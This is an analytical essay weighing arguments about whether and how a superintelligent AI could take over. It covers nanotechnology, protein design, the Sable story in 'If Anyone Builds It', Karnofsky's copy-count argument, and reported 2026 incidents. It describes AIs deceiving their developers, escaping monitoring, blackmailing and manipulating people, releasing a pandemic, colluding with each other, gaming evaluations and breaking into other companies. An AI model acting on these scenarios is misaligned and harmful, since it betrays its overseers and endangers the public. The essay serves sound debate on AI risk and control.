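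Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to titotal that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, not how fast human research moves. He gave about an 80% chance that a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible, and 95% if it could use any material and only had to be far more impressive than ordinary life. titotal put the chance for diamondoid at 10% or less, but was more than 95% sure that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist.

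So they nearly agree that technology can outperform biology, but disagree about how soon and by how much. Kokotajlo's wild guess was a 50% chance of seeing some kind of extremely powerful nanofactory, and 5% that it would be diamondoid. He imagined the superintelligences working openly, with an obedient nation of humans doing physical work for them. That is a much easier task than in Yudkowsky's scenario, where a single AI works in secret through one person who doesn't know what is going on.

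The choice of material affects how overwhelming the result would be. Another commenter explained that diamond-like machinery is supposed to have the advantage of stiffness, which would let each part move exactly as planned. Softer machines would behave more like cells, with parts that drift, steps that sometimes fail, and a need for constant repair. Yudkowsky has suggested that altered algae that could build computing hardware might be enough for an AI. That avoids the problems with diamond, but it requires getting living cells to make something like computer chips, which no cell has done.

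### Can thinking replace experiments?

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars start flickering in code and, over about six weeks, send about four million bits that form a picture. Another picture arrives ten years later, and more follow. Physicists soon work out that the pictures show objects in five-dimensional space, and by the fifth picture there are few surprises left. Humanity turns out to be living in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens. People eventually get onto the aliens' internet, learn more from their physics papers than the aliens had, and carry out the mail-order scenario against them. It is over in three days for the aliens, but humanity has had half a billion years to think.

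The story's moral is that people learn far less from their observations than they could. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. This is consistent with the rule that each yes-or-no observation can at most halve the possibilities. But getting close to that limit requires comparing vast numbers of hypotheses, and Yudkowsky describes the ideal case as one with infinite computing power. A webcam also can't detect the minute difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple, so the AI would be considering the right theory without an observation that favored it. But someone building a machine needs to know which design works. Even the physicists in the story have to make a major change to their theory when the third picture arrives.

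MIRI doesn't claim that an AI could do without experiments altogether. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, it uses the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the riding to twelve minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and twelve minutes, so it is only two and a half times faster. However fast the car, the trip can't take less than the hour in the shop. MIRI argues that a smart enough AI could shorten that hour as well, by:

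- finding the answer in data that already exist;
- thinking of a faster test that is just as reliable;
- running many quick but less reliable tests in parallel;
- testing many things at once and untangling the results afterwards;
- building equipment that runs experiments faster than people can;
- making a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true, and skipping the test.

MIRI's main example of the first method is Einstein. Astronomers tested general relativity on new data during the 1919 eclipse, but careful thinkers already had good reason to believe it, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. (MIRI says the test took eight years to come, though Einstein completed the theory only in 1915.) The example shows that old data can settle a new question. But astronomers had spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit, and Einstein was looking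 for a simple law. By contrast, the basic laws that govern molecules are already known, and the difficulty is working out what they imply for thousands of atoms at once.

The Human Genome Project is MIRI's example of people speeding up laboratory work. It was supposed to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but better methods and equipment let it finish two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. This is good evidence that a determined team can remove bottlenecks, but weaker evidence that a new technology could arrive in weeks, since the project still took thirteen years and its staff knew from the start what they had to measure.

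Critics reply that computation also has limits. In the LessWrong discussion *For FAI*, one participant compared building molecular machines to making LEGO structures by shaking the box while blindfolded. The participant also noted that the Schrödinger equation, which governs how atoms bond, becomes much harder to solve with every added particle. A complete description of 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations, but titotal says good ones can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A Go program can learn from a hundred thousand games a minute, whereas laboratory researchers have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed.

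titotal sees a dilemma for an AI working in secret. If it relies on human laboratories, it has to work at human speed. If it wants an automated laboratory, people have to build one first, and that would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligences with willing human helpers could build one in a year or two. Neither estimate is close to the week in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

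### AlphaFold and protein design

Protein folding is the one part of the scenario on which later events have clearly supported Yudkowsky. Critics used to question whether even a superintelligence could predict a protein's shape without a planet-sized computer. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the field's main prediction contest, and Fortune (2021) reported that the organizers declared the problem essentially solved. AlphaFold learned patterns from known proteins instead of simulating every atom, so the difficulty of an exact calculation turned out not to matter much.

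However, AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring in experiments. It also benefited from evolution, which has mostly kept proteins that fold reliably. Nobody has a comparable collection of working diamond machines for an AI to learn from.

The mail-order scenario also requires an AI to design new proteins, which is a different task from predicting the shapes of existing ones. Open-source AI tools for designing proteins already exist, and Microsoft researchers have used them in biosecurity work. But a design that looks right on a computer can still fail in the laboratory.

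A design method that worked only one time in ten would still be very useful to someone who could test the results. If each design succeeds or fails independently, there is about an 88% chance that at least one in a batch of twenty works (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if a machine needs ten different proteins and the designer gets one untested attempt at each, the chance that all ten work is one in ten billion. For the machine to have even a 50% chance of working, each protein would need a success rate of about 93%.

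A superintelligence would presumably do far better than one in ten. But unless its designs almost always worked, it would have to order proteins, test them and order again, perhaps many times. Major DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, although researchers at Microsoft have found gaps in that screening. Each extra round would also add time to Yudkowsky's one-week timeline and require more work from a helper who must not become suspicious about the vials.

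## The 2025 book's scenario: winning without nanotechnology

MIRI guesses that a superintelligence would have something like nanotechnology, but writes in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It that this guess "isn't critical to the argument" and that humanity would lose even if no single technology were enough to defeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore kept most of the nanotechnology material out of the book. The AI in their takeover story can't build whatever it likes from atoms, so it has to win with things people already have, such as money, computers, laboratories and other people's labor.

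### What the AI would have on its side

Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", deals with how a program stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone. According to AI Frontiers (2025) in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the internet already reaches into the physical world. An AI could pay or blackmail people to act for it, gain leverage over the systems that control infrastructure, and later act through robots.

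The book's real-life example of an AI raising money is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X. It asked its audience for money to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows that people will give money to an AI, but Truth Terminal asked openly. An AI planning a takeover would have to raise money without anyone working out what it was for.

Other advantages come from being software. A person takes about twenty years to grow up, while an AI can copy itself in minutes, and the copies can all work toward the same goal. They would also think fast, an advantage MIRI emphasizes in *The Problem*. Jakub Kraus's (2025) review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes its version of MIRI's army comparison, in which humanity is "a cavalry regiment from 1825". Unlike a modern army, though, a newly trained AI has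 no weapons, only its speed, its copies and its skill. Chapters 7 to 9 of the book describe how it might use these to gain power.

### The story of Sable

An AI company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that power AI. Sable has a lasting memory and thinks better when it has more machines. It produces more than a trillion units of thought during the run. If each were worth an English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all. This arithmetic comes from the book and is quoted in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes by AI in Context, a team that retold the story in a 40-minute video.

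During the run, Sable concludes that it could achieve more without Galvanic's restrictions. Galvanic notices nothing wrong and releases it to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks start working together. According to a summary by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, a copy of Sable is soon running on 2,000 unmonitored GPUs. Over the next two months it builds up money and contacts. It earns some of the money through remote work, befriends isolated people, influences lobbyists and promotes robotics research. It acts in the physical world almost entirely through people.

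After another three months, Sable's main worry is that someone will build a competing AI. It holds back rival companies but can't reach some military laboratories. It then causes a pandemic. Sable still needs workers to keep its computers running, so instead of trying to kill everyone at once, it chooses a disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and the shortage of workers ends resistance to automation. People begin manufacturing humanoid robots to fill the empty jobs, and these robots end Sable's dependence on human workers.

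Sable takes three years to understand its own mind well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It then becomes a superintelligence and develops molecular machines in about a week. Humanity has already lost control by the time Sable has this nanotechnology.

Three years is much longer than the single week in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario. A slow conflict should help the weaker side, as it helped the people who played Leela at rook odds with 90 minutes on the clock. Sable avoids this problem through secrecy rather than speed, since nobody knows there is a conflict. Kraus points out that intelligence agencies in the story blame humans for Sable's hacking, and that nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague.

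### What one story can prove

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose the Sable story because it was "plausible and easy to write". They don't offer it as a forecast. The story could instead have started with a decade of stalled progress followed by a breakthrough, or AI could have spread gradually through the economy, without a breakthrough, until coordinated AIs became able to take over. They write that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, because an outcome is easy to predict when almost every path leads to it.

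That is the right standard, and one story can't meet it. A story can make one route to humanity's defeat easier to imagine, but it can't show how many other routes would fail for the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and rely instead on the arguments in the first part of the book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that those arguments are also vague, and that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

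AI in Context addresses the narrower doubt that the story depends on abilities no AI has yet. In its retelling, Sable reasons in ordinary words, as most current models do, and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. The plot still works without a new kind of AI, but it requires a long run of successes, and Kraus sees each one as a point where people could stop Sable. Galvanic could take warning signs seriously and guard its models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could watch for signs of malice.

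Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that Sable has other options whenever one fails. That helps only if each attempt uses few resources and stays secret, since people who catch the AI may stop it from trying again.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had already argued in 2022 that AI wouldn't need to be much smarter than people to defeat them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that can do whatever a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its makers could use the same computing power to run a huge number of copies:

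copies running for a year = operations used in training / (operations per second for one copy × 31.5 million)

For example, a system that took 10³⁰ operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ a second to run gives about 320 million copies. Karnofsky calculated several hundred million, using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run, which might bring their number into the billions.

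Karnofsky compares this to a vast population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if the attackers were no smarter than they are.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much training the AI needs. Karnofsky assumed human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and noted that a later date would mean more copies. If the AI needed only one ten-thousandth of the training in the example, and each copy took the same computing power to run, the formula would give only about 32,000 copies. They would be more like the staff of a large company than a rival civilization, at least until they got more hardware.

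Karnofsky's argument assumes less about AIs' intelligence than Yudkowsky's does, but more about their cooperation. He asks readers to suppose that AIs everywhere coordinate to overthrow humanity. A single superintelligence might win without allies, but human-level AIs that split into factions would lose much of the advantage of numbers.

### Intelligence is not power

Even a brilliant AI starts without factories, soldiers or power stations. The distinction between intelligence and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their view, people control the world mainly because of their technology, not unusually good brains, so they focus on how much power people give AI rather than how intelligent it is. They expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, over decades, and to keep control of important decisions because unreliable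 systems are bad for business. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

If they are right about persuasion, Sable loses one of its main tools. Their point about adoption is harder to apply to a takeover, because an AI that can steal money or break into computers doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Karnofsky also thinks people will hand over much of the power, because companies will profit from using AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons, and the AIs can behave well until they are strong enough to win. He thinks the situation might be even more dangerous if people are more cautious and run only a few AIs, since one AI could then copy itself with little competition for computers.

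People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this makes a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AIs to find some property and human allies that protect them from a shutdown. He compares the problem to a revolution, where there are warning signs but fighting starts quickly once the rebels think they can win. But governments have defeated plenty of revolutions, so the comparison also gives some reason to think humans could stop the AIs.

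### How long would AI need people?

An AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself, which AI Impacts compares to murder-suicide. It would need people, or something to replace them, for mining, power generation, chip production and repairs. Companies designed the present supply chain to save money, so the AI might manage with a simpler one. But power stations would start to need repairs within weeks or months.

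In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could keep itself going and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

Lee's main evidence is that machines take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the discussion, he had written about small delivery robots that seemed ready to appear everywhere, and they still hadn't. Humanoid robots also need better hands, longer working lives and cheaper repairs. Production also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

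Cotra replies that companies have strong reasons to train AI on this kind of work, and that a smart enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, in which case better AI would make existing machines more useful. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and invent small, self-copying, partly biological machines, which would raise the uncertainties about nanotechnology again.

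But Sable doesn't need full independence to take control. Cotra and Lee also discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone. He expects it to take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee doubts that people would put up with it, but in the book the plague gives them a reason to.

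An AI's need for human labor therefore protects people's lives for a while, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay in control. Workers can stop an AI by refusing to maintain its power supply, but only if they know what it is doing and can act together. Sable's victims are unaware of what it is doing, and by the end they need its medical help to stay alive.

### The world before Sable

Christiano objected to *AGI Ruin* on different grounds in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that by the time an AI could decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, earlier AIs would either have killed people in more boring ways or have transformed human research. In his view, Yudkowsky's scenario puts an extraordinarily powerful AI in a world that hasn't changed much, whereas in a gradual takeoff no AI would face the defenses people have today.

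The objection still allows for an earlier defeat by less impressive machines, but it weakens the claim that one system would suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. Kraus makes a similar criticism of the book. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. Despite such advanced AI, the story's world has no meaningful AI regulation, Galvanic does no real safety testing, and nobody thinks to suspect an AI.

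Real events have since made that part of the plot outdated. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and by then the public already knew that AI agents had escaped control and attacked another company. People may still respond badly, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". But an investigator facing a strange cyberattack in 2026 has good reason to consider whether an AI was responsible.

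AI has also started to change the defenses. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien write in *One Year Closer* (2026), their review of the year after the book came out, that Anthropic found in March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. In April the company announced Project Glasswing to try to avert a cybersecurity crisis. This is the kind of early response that Christiano's argument predicts, though it didn't prevent the break-ins of that summer.

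Researchers still disagree about how much time remains for such responses. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. These estimates are for an intelligence explosion, not a takeover, but a sudden jump would leave less time for weaker AIs to help people prepare.

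### Would rival AIs help?

Kraus expects that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, many of which might resist a takeover by one of them. Yudkowsky rejects this hope in his 2022 list. The blog Bayesian Investor summarizes his view as being that AIs of similar power but different goals might cooperate closely enough to act as one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people wouldn't know how to keep any of these AIs on humanity's side, so the AIs could agree among themselves and leave people out.

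Kraus answers that people might not need perfect control over every system to prevent widespread collusion. A few AIs that reliably reported suspicious behavior could ruin a secret plan. Karnofsky doesn't think having many owners is enough by itself, because the outcome depends on the total strength of the AIs that would side against humanity.

Rivals matter more in the Sable story than the book's replies suggest. Sable spends months holding back its competitors and causes the pandemic partly because it can't stop all of them. If even one of the rival military laboratories had produced an AI that people could trust, the ending might have been different.

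### The incidents of 2026

Real AI agents have now done some of what Sable does. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe how agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed only part of this at the end of July. The agents had worked together in large groups to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and some had sacrificed themselves for the others.

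In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. This is strong evidence for the step in which Sable's copies start working together, and it makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination more plausible. It is weaker evidence that AIs from competing companies would unite, because these agents all belonged to OpenAI. METR also found that their main aim seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored, which is much easier than keeping control of territory or infrastructure.

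The other major incident involved persuasion. During a cybersecurity test that month by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model acted against a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, reported that no harm resulted. An AI can evidently try to manipulate a stranger without being told to, but this attempt failed, and managing the thousands of people who help Sable would be much harder.

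The delay before the public learned about the OpenAI agents also matters, because Sable's plan depends on secrecy. People outside the company knew little for weeks, and the first announcements understated what had happened. But investigators identified AI as the cause, which nobody in the book manages to do. None of the agents is known to have kept any power once people set out to stop them, and none controlled factories, robots or an energy supply that could have helped them keep it.

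These events haven't persuaded everyone that a takeover is close. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that AI already causes harm but dismisses talk of imminent extinction as fantasy.

Christiano has become much more worried. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes Christiano's scenario as a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. In this scenario, a group of agents gains control of the company that made them, escapes, and multiplies into billions of copies that take over the internet's infrastructure and then the government. This is closer to Karnofsky's huge population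 than to mail-order DNA. The early steps resemble what happened in 2026, but the agents would then have to keep the computers and electricity they need while people try to take them back.
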